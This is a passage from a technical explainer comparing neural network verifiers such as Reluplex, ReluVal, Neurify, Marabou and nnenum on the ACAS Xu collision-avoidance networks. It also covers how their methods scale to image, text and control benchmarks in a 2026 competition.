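Neither case can exceed 5.5, so the property holds. ReluVal's shortcut would have proved the property in this small example without a split, but in ReluVal's own measurements the shortcut seldom helped as much on the ACAS Xu networks.

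Neurify's linear programs are much smaller than Reluplex's. Their only variables are the network's inputs (five for ACAS Xu), while Reluplex has two variables for each of the 300 ReLUs. But Neurify's solver works with relaxed formulas and cannot correct their errors without further splits. A reviewer also complained that the paper did not clearly explain how Neurify recalculates the bounds l and u after a split.

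On the ACAS Xu networks, however, Neurify apparently did not use this procedure. According to *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, it handles these networks much as ReluVal does, by repeatedly splitting the input region and sampling points at random, and it calls linear solvers only for other networks. If so, its speedup over ReluVal on this benchmark came mainly from the tighter relaxation. ReLU splitting was more important for the image and driving networks that the Neurify paper also covers.

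### Neurify's results

With a limit of one hour per instance, Neurify decided all 178 ACAS Xu instances in its paper. The property held in 141 of them and failed in 37. The 178 include the original 171 instances and seven more from φ11 to φ15, five properties that Wang and colleagues had added in the ReluVal paper. Most of the added properties resemble earlier ones. For example, φ12 requires N3,3 to advise COC throughout the region of φ1.

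| Property | Neurify (seconds) | Speedup over Reluplex | Speedup over ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 459 | >967 | 32 |
| φ2 | 16,492 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| φ3 | 601 | 58 | 32 |
| φ4 | 55 | 255 | 8.1 |
| φ5 | 21 | 1,086 | 10 |
| φ6 | 1.5 | 148,872 | 31 |
| φ7 | 564 | >153 | 16 |
| φ8 | 33 | 1,302 | 1.2 |
| φ9 | 921 | 126 | 17 |
| φ10 | 1.2 | 20,416 | 9.4 |

Neurify took 5.3 hours in total to check the ten properties, and φ2 accounted for 86% of that time. The times given for Reluplex and ReluVal match those in the ReluVal paper to the hundredth of a second, so Wang and colleagues evidently reused them instead of rerunning the programs. Neurify ran on a server with 8 cores, possibly the same machine as in the ReluVal paper, since the operating system and the 256 GB of memory match. Extra cores are therefore unlikely to explain Neurify's lead over ReluVal.

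Neurify's times are also close to ReluVal's in the 2020 desktop test: 459 seconds compared with 467 for φ1, 601 with 759 for φ3, and 55 with 56 for φ4. The public version of ReluVal may have included Neurify's relaxation by then, which would explain why it was so much faster than in the ReluVal paper.

### The averages of 200, 5,000 and 20

The headline figures are averages of widely varying ratios, and neither paper explains how the averages were calculated. The Neurify paper's introduction gives 5,000 as the average speedup over Reluplex, but its results section says the speedup is "up to" 5,000. The table of results contradicts the "up to" claim, since five of its 15 speedups are above 5,000 and the highest is 148,872.

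The usual ways of averaging over all 15 properties, with timeouts counted at the time when Reluplex stopped, give:

| | ReluVal over Reluplex | Neurify over Reluplex | Neurify over ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 200 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Mean of the speedups | 2,300 | 14,200 | 16 |
| Geometric mean | 120 | 1,200 | 10 |
| Median | 107 | 1,086 | 10 |
| Ratio of total times | 8.5 | 78 | 9.2 |

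The arithmetic mean of the speedups depends heavily on single properties. φ12, which took ReluVal a tenth of a second, contributes 71% of ReluVal's mean speedup over Reluplex, and φ6 contributes 70% of Neurify's. The ratio of total times depends on the slowest properties, above all φ2. The median speedup better represents a typical property. It is about 100 times for ReluVal and about 1,000 times for Neurify, including any gain from extra cores.

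### Independent tests of Neurify

Neurify's speed on φ1 does not seem to depend on parallel computing alone. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) compared it with other verifiers on this property and included a single-threaded version for fairness. Neurify proved φ1 on all 45 networks, while Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, timed out on 13.

A broader test in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* covered φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, with 8 cores and one hour per instance. Neurify solved 172 of the 180 instances. It proved 133 of the 135 true properties, in an average of 11 seconds each, but found violations in only 39 of the 45 false ones, in an average of 107 seconds. The paper attributes the weaker result on false properties to luck, because Neurify's fast splitting of the input region helps it prove properties, but it finds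 a violation only if a randomly sampled point hits one.

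## How did Marabou and nnenum solve the remaining cases?

Neurify left eight of the 180 instances of φ1 to φ4 undecided in the independent test, but two other verifiers decided them all. Marabou, which the Reluplex team released in 2019, used 64 processor cores and took up to two hours per instance. nnenum ran on a laptop and took less than seven minutes per instance, as Bak, Tran and colleagues reported in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020).

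### What Marabou kept from Reluplex and what it added

Marabou keeps Reluplex's search, which alternates simplex steps with repairs to violated ReLUs and splits a ReLU into cases only after too many repairs. It can also handle a maximum this way, without extra ReLUs, by splitting y = max(x₁, x₂) into the case y = x₁ with x₁ ≥ x₂ and the case y = x₂ with x₂ ≥ x₁.

Reluplex used GLPK, a free software library, for its linear programming. Translating each query for GLPK and reading back the result took so much time that it limited the speed of the whole program. GLPK also tends to push variables to their upper or lower bounds, which suits ordinary linear programs better than networks, because a ReLU may need a value in between. Marabou's developers therefore wrote their own simplex program.

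Marabou also tightens bounds differently from Reluplex, which worked from one constraint at a time and did not use the network's layer structure. Marabou still tightens bounds from individual constraints, but it also stores the layer structure and passes ReluVal's symbolic intervals through it. This step starts from the latest bounds, including those a split has just introduced, and returns any tighter bounds to the search.

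Marabou also has a *divide-and-conquer mode*, which combines ReLU splitting with input splitting. It first tries the whole query with a short time limit. If time runs out, it splits the input region into smaller pieces and queues each one with a longer limit. This solves the easy parts early and gives the hard parts more time. In the ACAS Xu experiments, the first limit was 5 seconds, each split produced four pieces, and the limit grew by half with each round of splitting. If every piece kept timing out, three rounds would produce 64 pieces with a limit of about 17 seconds each.

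Separate cores can work on separate pieces. According to the developers, the mode often saves time even on one core.

### Marabou's results on ACAS Xu

The developers ran Marabou on the 180 instances of φ1 to φ4, with four cores and a limit of one hour per instance, and compared it with Reluplex, ReluVal and Planet. They published plots of the running times rather than counts. Marabou was generally faster than Planet and slower than ReluVal, although it beat ReluVal on some instances. The developers concluded that Marabou needed more reasoning about the network as a whole, which is ReluVal's strength.

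More cores narrowed the gap. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster than ReluVal on average. Both tools solved every instance within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

An independent test on easier properties was less flattering. *NNV* reports running times for φ3 and φ4 relative to its own exact method, from which the speed of the other tools follows:

| | φ3 | φ4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Marabou compared with Reluplex | 1.5 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
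| Divide-and-conquer mode compared with plain Marabou | 5.7 times slower | 3.0 times slower |

The regions of φ3 and φ4 are small and most of these instances are easy, so splitting the regions probably took more time than it saved. The mode seems to help on hard instances and with many cores, as it was designed to.

### Path enumeration

nnenum has a different starting point. Marabou searches for a single violating input, while nnenum pushes the entire input region through the network and calculates exactly which scores can come out. The method, *geometric path enumeration*, first appeared in NNV, a program written in MATLAB. Bak and colleagues wrote a much faster version.

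nnenum passes the region through the network one ReLU at a time. If a ReLU is active throughout the region, nothing changes. If it is inactive throughout, its output becomes zero. If it is active in only part of the region, nnenum splits the region in two where the ReLU's incoming sum is zero and follows each part separately. A *path* is one combination of active and inactive ReLUs that inputs in the region produce. Within a path, the scores are exact linear functions of the inputs.

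To do this quickly, a program needs a way of storing sets that makes both weighted sums and cuts cheap. nnenum uses a *star set*, which consists of all points

x = c + Gα, where α satisfies a list of linear inequalities P.

For an ACAS Xu network, α holds the five inputs, and P starts as the bounds of the input region. The vector c and the matrix G turn these inputs into the 50 values of the current layer. The three operations are then simple:

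- *Weighted sums*: for a layer with weights W and biases b, replace c with Wc + b and G with WG. P stays the same.
- *Cut at unit n*: add the inequality cₙ + Gₙα ≥ 0 to P for the active part, and cₙ + Gₙα ≤ 0 for the inactive part, where Gₙ is row n of G.
- *Inactive unit*: set row n of c and G to zero.

None of these steps loses precision. At the end, a linear program checks whether any α in P gives scores that violate the property. If one does, that α is the violating input.

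### An example with two ReLUs

An example network has inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and two hidden units in successive layers. Unit A receives x − y and has output a. Unit B receives a − y and has output b. The network's output is f = a − b, and the property to verify is that f never exceeds 0.6.

Plain intervals put both a and b between 0 and 1, so f could be as high as 1. nnenum's path enumeration starts with the whole square. There x − y can be positive or negative, so nnenum cuts the square along the diagonal x = y.

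Where x ≤ y, A is inactive and a is 0. B's input is then −y, which is never positive, so B is also inactive and nnenum doesn't need to cut this region again. Where x ≥ y, A is active and B's input is (x − y) − y = x − 2y. This can be positive or negative, so nnenum cuts this region again, along the line x = 2y.

| Path | Inputs | a | b | f | Highest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B inactive | x ≤ y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
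| A active, B inactive | y ≤ x ≤ 2y | x − y | 0 | x − y | 0.5 |
| A and B active | x ≥ 2y | x − y | x − 2y | y | 0.5 |

The highest possible output is 0.5, so the property holds. Two ReLUs allow four combinations of active and inactive states, but no input makes A inactive and B active with a positive output.

The same effect makes the method feasible on real networks. For example, nnenum found only 338,600 paths for φ9 and 484,555 for φ2 on N4,2. The number of paths depends heavily on the size of the input region, and for φ7, which covers the whole domain, nnenum explored hundreds of millions.

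### Making it fast

nnenum spends most of its running time checking whether each ReLU can be both active and inactive within the current star. Checking this directly takes two linear programs per ReLU, one to find the lowest possible incoming sum and one to find the highest. Bak (2020) explains in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that most of the improvements reduce the number of linear programs that must be solved.

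Bak and colleagues first changed the order of the search. NNV works roughly layer by layer, keeping all the stars of one layer before moving to the next. nnenum follows one path to the end before starting another, so it can stop at the first violation. The starting version also made two copies of the star, added one side of the cut to each, and tested whether either was empty. Calculating the lowest and highest sums directly was faster.

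The next improvement is to keep one sample input with each star. If the sample gives a unit a positive sum, the unit's highest sum over the star must also be positive, so only the lowest sum needs checking, which takes one linear program.

A *zonotope* can often avoid even that one. It has the same c and G as the star, but its α ranges over a plain box, with each αᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ. No linear program is necessary for the highest value of a unit, which is

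cₙ + Σ max(gᵢlᵢ, gᵢuᵢ),

where gᵢ are the entries of row n of G. The zonotope ignores the cuts and so contains the whole star. If its range stays on one side of zero, the star's does too. In the example, the box alone shows that −y is never positive. Only if the zonotope's range includes zero does nnenum turn to linear programming.

Ignoring the cuts makes the zonotope less accurate with every split, so nnenum shrinks its box where it can. In the example, the cut x ≥ y leaves the box unchanged, but x ≥ 2y limits y to at most 0.5, which halves the box. Bak and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the box. One finds the smallest possible box by solving ten linear programs for the five inputs. The other uses only the newest cut and no linear programs, and it worked better although it is cruder.

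nnenum also checks all the units of a layer before the first cut in that layer. A unit that is stable in the whole star remains stable in every part of it, so nnenum need not check it again after each cut. Finally, several threads share out the stars, much as ReluVal's threads share out boxes.

Bak and colleagues tested these changes on the 180 instances, allowing ten minutes for each. Each row in the table below adds one change to the version above it, and the counts come from the running times they published.

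| Version | Instances decided | φ1 on N1,1 (seconds) | φ3 on N1,1 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 90 | timeout | 561 |
| One path at a time | 124 | timeout | 526 |
| Lowest and highest sums instead of copies | 131 | 399 | 232 |
| Sample input | 147 | 166 | 116 |
| Zonotope test | 147 | 159 | 80 |
| Whole layer checked at once | 152 | 129 | 58 |
| Shrinking box | 166 | 50 | 58 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 10 | 12 |

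The new search order solved 34 more instances, all of them violations of φ2. Changing the order cannot help much when a property is true, because nnenum has to visit every path anyway. The zonotope test saved time on many instances, but nnenum solved no additional ones within the time limit until it could also shrink the box.

Only 14 of the 180 instances needed more than one thread, and all 14 belong to φ1. A single thread decided the rest, including all of φ2, φ3 and φ4. Extra threads also sped up the hard φ2 instance for N4,2, which took 655 seconds on one thread, 125 on the laptop's 12 threads, and about 15 on a rented server with 48 cores.

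### nnenum compared with other verifiers

Bak and colleagues then ran nnenum, Neurify, Marabou and NNV's exact method on the same laptop, which had six cores, again with ten minutes per instance. Counting their published results gives:

| Property | nnenum | Neurify | Marabou | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| φ2 | 45 | 38 | 24 | 0 |
| φ3 | 45 | 45 | 32 | 45 |
| φ4 | 45 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
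| Total (of 180) | 180 | 173 | 112 | 90 |

nnenum was the only verifier to decide everything, and its slowest instance took 408 seconds. But it was not always the fastest. Neurify proved φ1 on all 45 networks in under five minutes altogether, while nnenum needed 78 minutes. Bak and colleagues explain that COC's score stays so far below φ1's limit that a rough bound is enough to prove the property. Path enumeration gains nothing from a wide margin, since it visits every path regardless.

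On φ3 the order reversed, and nnenum took about a minute and a half while Neurify took about seven and a half minutes, probably because the margins there are narrower. On the easiest instances, most of nnenum's time is the 0.6 seconds Python takes to start, during which Neurify can finish 80 instances.

All seven instances that Neurify missed belong to φ2. Five are violations, which nnenum found in at most 24 seconds. nnenum also proved that the property holds in the other two, on N3,3 and N4,2, which no other verifier in the test did. According to Bak and colleagues, no tool had solved the N4,2 instance in an earlier evaluation by Marabou's developers, which had a time limit of nearly an hour.

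These two proofs also correct the original results. Katz and colleagues tested φ2 on 36 networks, including N3,3 and N4,2, and reported one proof and 35 violations. If φ2 holds on both N3,3 and N4,2, at least one of those violations was false. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that Reluplex returned false counterexamples to φ2 on two networks, probably the same two.

The Marabou figure deserves some caution because Bak and colleagues used the divide-and-conquer mode, with the settings its developers had recommended, but plain Marabou had been faster on φ3 and φ4 in NNV's test. Even the six trivial violations of φ3 and φ4 took Marabou 12 seconds each, compared with two seconds or less for NNV.

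nnenum may also have had a home advantage, because Bak and colleagues chose its improvements by their effect on the same 180 instances. They acknowledge a risk of overfitting, though they consider the benchmark varied enough to be a fair test. Rounding errors could affect nnenum as they could Reluplex, but in this test the verifiers never contradicted one another.

The ten-minute limit did not apply to φ5 through φ10. The table gives running times in seconds, and a dash means the verifier produced no result.

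| Property | Verdict | nnenum | Neurify | NNV | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ5 | holds | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| φ6 | holds | 143 | 4 | 13,842 | 30,180 |
| φ7 | violated | 5,948 | 804 | – | – |
| φ8 | violated | 0.7 | 64 | – | – |
| φ9 | holds | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| φ10 | holds | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

φ7 is therefore false: for some input, N1,9 advises a strong turn despite the large vertical separation. nnenum needed 99 minutes to find one, so its ten-minute record applies only to φ1 to φ4.

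φ9 allows a comparison with a fifth program, ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois. ERAN pushes a single zonotope through the network and resorts to a solver for mixed-integer programs where that is too imprecise. It took 318 seconds, more than three times as long as nnenum. ERAN's method for φ9 first cuts the input region into 6,300 pieces, a number that its developers had fixed in the code for this property. Its running time does not include the effort of finding that number. At the time ERAN supported no other ACAS Xu property.

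The comparison with NNV on φ9 is the clearest evidence that careful programming matters. Both programs explored the same 338,600 paths, but nnenum was about 140 times faster. Path enumeration can be faster than both Neurify's and ERAN's methods on this property, but a reader who saw only NNV's results would have concluded that it is much slower.

### Approximating first and splitting later

Exact enumeration wastes computation when a rough bound is enough, as φ1 shows. NNV also has an approximate method that encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle instead of cutting the star, but it proved only 68 of the 180 instances in tests by Bak and colleagues. The next version of nnenum combined the two approaches by first trying to prove the property with approximations and splitting a ReLU only if that failed.

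*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), which applies the same idea to pairs of networks, describes one such approximation. It encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU in a parallelogram whose sloping edges are the two lines that Neurify uses, and it adds one new variable to the set to represent the unknown error.

In the two-unit example, A's sum lies between −1 and 1, so the parallelogram gives

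a = (x − y)/2 + e, with 0 ≤ e ≤ 0.5.

The computed range of B's sum, a − y, is now −1.5 to 1, although the sum never falls below −1. The wider range makes B's parallelogram taller, raising its maximum error from 0.5 to 0.6. The final bound is f ≤ 0.7, too high to prove that f stays below 0.6. In a network with six layers of 50 units, errors in one layer can cause larger errors in the next, an effect Bak calls an "error snowball".

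Splitting A alone is enough to repair the proof. If A is inactive, f is 0. If A is active, a linear program puts B's sum, x − 2y, between −1 and 1. The lower edge of B's parallelogram then gives b ≥ (x − 2y)/2, so

f ≤ (x − y) − (x − 2y)/2 = x/2 ≤ 0.5.

The proof uses two sets instead of three, because B no longer needs a cut. In a deep network, avoiding a cut near the input can eliminate many paths.

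According to *nnenum* (2021), the paper on the new version, simply adding approximation and refinement made the program slower because of the growing errors. The verifier presumably spent time on approximations that failed and then had to split anyway. The new version therefore uses approximations of different precision. In the program's documentation, also titled *nnenum*, Bak lists three types of zonotope as well as star sets with triangle approximations. The program can also search for violations with standard attack methods.

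This version competed in the first VNN-COMP in 2020, where six tools submitted results for 186 ACAS Xu instances. Bak reports that it was the only tool to decide all of them, each in under 10 seconds. These included φ7, which had taken 99 minutes with exact enumeration on the laptop. Different hardware may explain part of the speedup, but not most of a factor of nearly 600. nnenum has since fallen behind on the competition's wider range of networks, and Ladner and colleagues list it 11th of 13 in 2026.

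### The five verifiers side by side

The results from each verifier's own paper are not comparable because the instances, time limits and hardware differ. Only the last column shows verifiers under the same conditions, with φ1 to φ4 tested on all 45 networks, a ten-minute limit per instance and the same six-core laptop. That test did not include Reluplex or ReluVal.

| Verifier | Method | What it splits | Decided in its own paper | Time and hardware in its own paper | Decided in the joint test |
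|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex (2017) | simplex with ReLU repairs | ReLUs | 166 of 171 | 10 days of machine time, excluding timeouts | – |
| ReluVal (2018) | symbolic intervals | input region | 169 of 169 | 49 hours in total, 8 or 16 cores | – |
| Neurify (2018) | symbolic intervals with linear relaxation | input region (on these networks) | 178 of 178 | 5.3 hours for φ1 to φ10, 8 cores | 173 of 180 |
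| Marabou (2019) | simplex with ReLU repairs and symbolic intervals | ReLUs and input region | 180 of 180 | up to 2 hours per instance, 64 cores | 112 of 180 |
| nnenum (2020) | exact path enumeration with star sets | ReLUs | 186 of 186 | 3.2 hours in total, 6 cores | 180 of 180 |

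## What did five inputs and 300 ReLUs hide about scaling?

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so input splitting takes little computation. They also have only 300 ReLUs, many of them stable in the regions that the properties cover, which keeps ReLU splitting and path enumeration manageable. On other networks, the computation needed for input splitting can grow separately from that needed for ReLU splitting and path enumeration, so verifiers that perform almost equally well on ACAS Xu can perform very differently.

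### Boxes in many dimensions

A verifier that splits inputs needs small boxes, and the number needed to fill a region grows with the number of inputs that can vary. Cutting each of d input ranges into four pieces gives 4ᵈ boxes. The last column below shows how finely a verifier could cut each range if it could check about a billion (2³⁰) boxes.

| Inputs | Boxes with four pieces per input | Cuts possible with a billion boxes |
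|---|---|---|
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 1,024 | 64 pieces per input |
| 30 (sentence classification) | about 10¹⁸ | 2 pieces per input |
| 784 (MNIST images) | about 10⁴⁷² | 30 inputs in halves, 754 uncut |

The ReluVal paper appears to promise something much better. Wang and colleagues write that splitting the input region into N pieces makes the error at least N times smaller, regardless of the number of inputs. Their proof cuts each range Xᵢ into N equal pieces, Xᵢ,₁ to Xᵢ,N, and defines the refined output range as

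F(X₁,₁, …, X_d,₁) ∪ F(X₁,₂, …, X_d,₂) ∪ … ∪ F(X₁,N, …, X_d,N),

where F is the range that interval arithmetic calculates for a box. Each box in this union combines pieces with the same number, so the boxes lie only along the diagonal of the region. With five inputs and N = 4, the formula covers 4 of the 1,024 boxes, or 0.4% of the region.

As written, the formula isn't sound. Take f = x − y with both inputs between 0 and 1, so f ranges from −1 to 1. For N = 2, the inputs are both at most ½ in one diagonal box and both at least ½ in the other. Both boxes give the same range, −½ to ½, so their union misses half of the true range.

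A full grid of Nᵈ boxes fixes the proof, but halving the error bound then takes 32 boxes for ACAS Xu's five inputs, about a billion for 30 inputs, and about 10²³⁶ for 784. The mistake affects only the proof, because the program bisects whole boxes and keeps both halves, so it leaves no gaps.

These counts describe a uniform grid, and a real search needs far fewer boxes. ReluVal cuts only where its bounds are too loose, so it may need no cuts, even with 784 inputs. Cutting becomes ineffective when the bounds are too loose and many inputs contribute to the error, because cutting any one of them then reduces the error very little.

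### How the number of paths grows

Path enumeration and ReLU splitting have a different worst case, 2ⁿ combinations for n unstable ReLUs. How many of these combinations occur also depends on the inputs.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and ten units that receive x − 1/11, x − 2/11 and so on, up to x − 10/11. All ten ReLUs are unstable, but they become active one after another as x rises, so there are only 11 paths. If the network instead has ten such inputs and each unit receives a different input minus ½, the units can switch independently, which gives 1,024 paths.

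In general, each unstable unit in the first layer cuts the input region along a flat surface. By a classical result in geometry, n such cuts divide a region with d dimensions into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 50 units and five inputs this is 2,369,936, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Each later layer can cut every piece again in the same way, so six layers allow at most about 10³⁸ paths, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The five inputs therefore help path enumeration as well as input splitting.

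A verifier could never visit 10³⁸ paths. Enumeration is still feasible because most properties cover small regions where many ReLUs are stable, and because a violation can end the search early. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, 10,000 pieces were enough to identify most of the networks that violate φ2.

Even so, some ACAS Xu instances are close to the limit of exact methods. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* reports that its exact method did worse than ReluVal on φ1 and attributes this to the large number of pieces in that property's region. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), exact analysis of φ2 exceeded a 48-hour limit on three networks.

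Approximation avoids the growth in paths but can fail to prove properties that hold. In *NNV*'s tests, the approximate method took 52 seconds for φ3, compared with 1,371 for the exact method, but it proved the property on only 29 of the 42 networks where it holds.

The number of unstable ReLUs also depends on how a network expresses its function. Suppose a unit's incoming sum z lies between 1 and 3. Its ReLU is stable and simply passes z on. But z also equals

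ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which contains two unstable ReLUs and gives exactly the same output. Relusplitter, a tool whose test cases are part of the 2026 competition, exploits this possibility. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the tool destabilizes stable units without changing what the network computes, which makes the same property harder to verify. ACAS Xu networks are among those it starts from.

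### ReluVal and Neurify on larger inputs

The ReluVal paper includes a first test beyond five inputs, on an MNIST digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 units. ReluVal tried to prove that changing pixel values by up to r each would not alter the predicted digit. It succeeded for 956 of 1,000 images at r = 1 and for 721 at r = 2, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255.

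The paper's introduction gives a more impressive result, with 39.4% of 5,000 images proved robust to changes of up to 5. This is hard to reconcile with the results section, which describes 1,000 images and five radii, from 1 to 5, with the share of proofs dropping quickly to zero. The 5,000 is probably 1,000 images times five radii. If so, 39.4% means 1,970 proofs, of which 1,677 come from the two smallest radii and 293 from the other three combined. The later Neurify paper also reports that ReluVal always timed out on its MNIST networks at radii of 5 and above.

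Neurify handles images by splitting ReLUs, and its paper contains the most direct comparison of ReLU splitting with input splitting. Wang and colleagues gave ReluVal, which splits inputs, Neurify's tighter relaxation, so the main remaining difference was what each program split. On three MNIST networks, with ten minutes per image, the relaxation alone helped ReluVal decide 15% more cases on average. Replacing input splitting with ReLU splitting then increased the number of cases decided by up to another 65%. The improved ReluVal still usually timed out at large radii, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the number of inputs.

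ReLU splitting also reached a limit as the networks grew. All the networks below take 784 pixels as input, and Neurify ran with a one-hour timeout per case.

| Hidden ReLUs | Cases | Decided | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 100 | 500 | 465 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 500 | 363 | 27% |
| 4,804 (convolutional) | 800 | 567 | 29% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it includes more radii, both small and large. Its breakdown shows where ReLU splitting stopped producing proofs. At a radius of 5, Neurify proved 86 of 100 images robust. At 10 it proved one, and at 15 and 25 it proved none, though it found violations for 20 and 55 images. (The paper's summary table swaps the numbers of proofs and violations for this network.)

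Neurify could handle networks with many inputs when they had few ReLUs. Three networks that detect malicious Android apps each have 545,334 inputs. Neurify decided 479 of 500 cases on the one with 100 ReLUs and 324 of 500 on the one with 400. Most of the decided cases were violations, which can be proved with a single counterexample. The property also lets an attacker add permissions to an app but not change its functions, so many of the inputs were presumably fixed.

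The largest network in the paper is DAVE, a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. The property to verify is that the steering angle changes by less than 30 degrees. Neurify decided 162 of 220 cases within an hour each. It proved the property for five of ten images when every pixel value could change independently by up to 1, for one image when the limit was 2, and for none when the limit was 5 or more.

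Changes in brightness were much easier to verify. Neurify proved the property for all ten images when brightness could shift by up to 10. Such a shift changes all pixels together, so only one number varies, and Neurify splits its range. Input splitting can therefore work on a network with 30,000 inputs if the property lets them vary only along a single line. The brightness property is also weaker, since that line is only part of the region covered by independent pixel changes.

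### The same verifiers on four benchmarks in 2026

The 2026 competition ran the same verifiers on many networks. Four benchmarks from the report by Ladner and colleagues separate the two limits fairly well:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network | Time limit per instance | Properties that hold | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 ReLUs | 116 s | 139 | 47 |
| TLL | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million parameters | about 600 s | 20 | 12 |
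| SafeNLP | 30 | 128 ReLUs | 20 s | 418 | 662 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 1,750 ReLUs | about 30 s | at least 25 | at least 127 |

TLL consists of synthetic networks with a lattice structure. SafeNLP's networks classify sentences, for example to recognize when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains the resulting points for a sentence and its paraphrases. Each network has about 4,000 parameters, a third as many as an ACAS Xu network. The CORA benchmark consists of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 units.

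The competition reports the share of instances solved, which includes both proofs and violations. The next table counts only the properties each verifier proved. α,β-CROWN, the winner, uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds and splits the problem where they are too loose. Vibecheck, the runner-up, combines several methods. SuperSimple is deliberately basic and calculates linear bounds without splitting. The team that made the verifier CORA also made the benchmark of that name. A dash means the verifier has no result.

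| Verifier | ACAS Xu (139) | TLL (20) | SafeNLP (418) | CORA benchmark (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 20 | 418 | 25 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 20 | 418 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 20 | 387 | 24 |
| CORA | 137 | 19 | 258 | 21 |
| nnenum | 139 | 3 | 262 | 21 |
| NNV | 130 | 8 | 254 | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 6 | 162 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | – | 161 | 21 |

SuperSimple, the baseline here, proved 39% of the true properties on both ACAS Xu and SafeNLP, so about 61% on each benchmark needed more than basic bounds. On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved all of the remaining 85 properties and CORA proved 83. On SafeNLP, if nnenum and CORA also solved the instances that SuperSimple did, they each proved only about 100 of the remaining 257, while PyRAT proved about 226.

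The shorter time limit on SafeNLP explains part of the gap for some verifiers, but probably not for CORA and nnenum. CORA proved φ1 on every ACAS Xu network in under 8 seconds, and nnenum took less than 20 seconds on 41 of the 45. NNV, by contrast, needed about 19 seconds even on the easiest of these networks.

The number of inputs is a more likely cause, and it also affects path enumeration. By the formula above, a layer of 128 units can divide a region with five inputs into at most 276 million pieces. With 30 inputs, the maximum is about 2 × 10²⁹, so SafeNLP's single hidden layer can produce far more paths than expected for its size. The margins between the two classes may also be narrower than those between the advisories, and the competition results do not separate these causes.

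SobolBox solved 84.4% of ACAS Xu and 18.8% of SafeNLP, but the difference in dimension may not explain the gap. Instead of splitting inputs, it samples points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. On φ1, each of these answers took between 64 and 70 seconds, more than three times the time limit on SafeNLP, which probably explains why SobolBox never reported that a property holds there.

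SobolBox also found only 31% of the violations in SafeNLP, compared with 89% in ACAS Xu. Sampling 30 dimensions is harder than sampling five, but the time limit may have contributed here too. SuperSimple found all 662 SafeNLP violations with a gradient-based attack, so they were not hard to find.

nnenum's totals also need a closer look. It solved 98.4% of ACAS Xu, 77.9% of SafeNLP and 12.2% of the CORA benchmark, which looks like a collapse as the inputs increase. But on the CORA benchmark it proved 21 of the 25 properties known to hold, and its low total comes from finding only one of 127 violations. SuperSimple found 126 of them. The 12.2% therefore says more about nnenum's search for counterexamples than about path growth. Nor do the 21 proofs show that path enumeration works on images, because SuperSimple proved just as many without splitting anything.

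TLL gives better evidence of path growth. Its networks have only two inputs, but nnenum proved three of the 20 true properties with about ten minutes for each. Agate, an early version of a verifier that splits inputs and uses plain interval bounds, proved six. On ACAS Xu, nnenum did better, proving 139 to Agate's 85. There were few TLL instances and the two programs used different hardware, but one would expect this reversal on networks with very few inputs and very many ReLUs.

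The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. One of the competition's image classifiers has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN still proved all 18 of the classifier's properties, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to a slight change in every pixel. When a change is small enough, few ReLUs become unstable, however many the network has.

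### Choosing what to split

Several verifiers now split inputs or ReLUs depending on the network, as Neurify apparently did in 2018. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, can split inputs on smaller networks and splits ReLUs on larger ones. CORA splits both at the same time.

The developers' descriptions of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck do not specify which kind of method they use on ACAS Xu. A high score on ACAS Xu is therefore no evidence that a verifier's method for images works, because the verifier may use a different method for images.

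### The case for small networks

Despite these limits, small networks are useful because verifiers can decide every instance in a benchmark. Three did so for all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2026, so researchers can compare any new method with a complete set of answers. This is rarely possible with image classifiers. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each left 28 of 180 instances undecided. In a separate test of six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The SoundnessBench paper, which introduces another competition benchmark, points out that without known answers to hard instances, it is difficult to tell whether a verifier's proof is correct.

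Having few inputs is also realistic for many control systems, whose networks often receive a handful of physical measurements instead of an image. The competition's cersyve benchmark, for example, covers nine common control tasks with two to six state variables.

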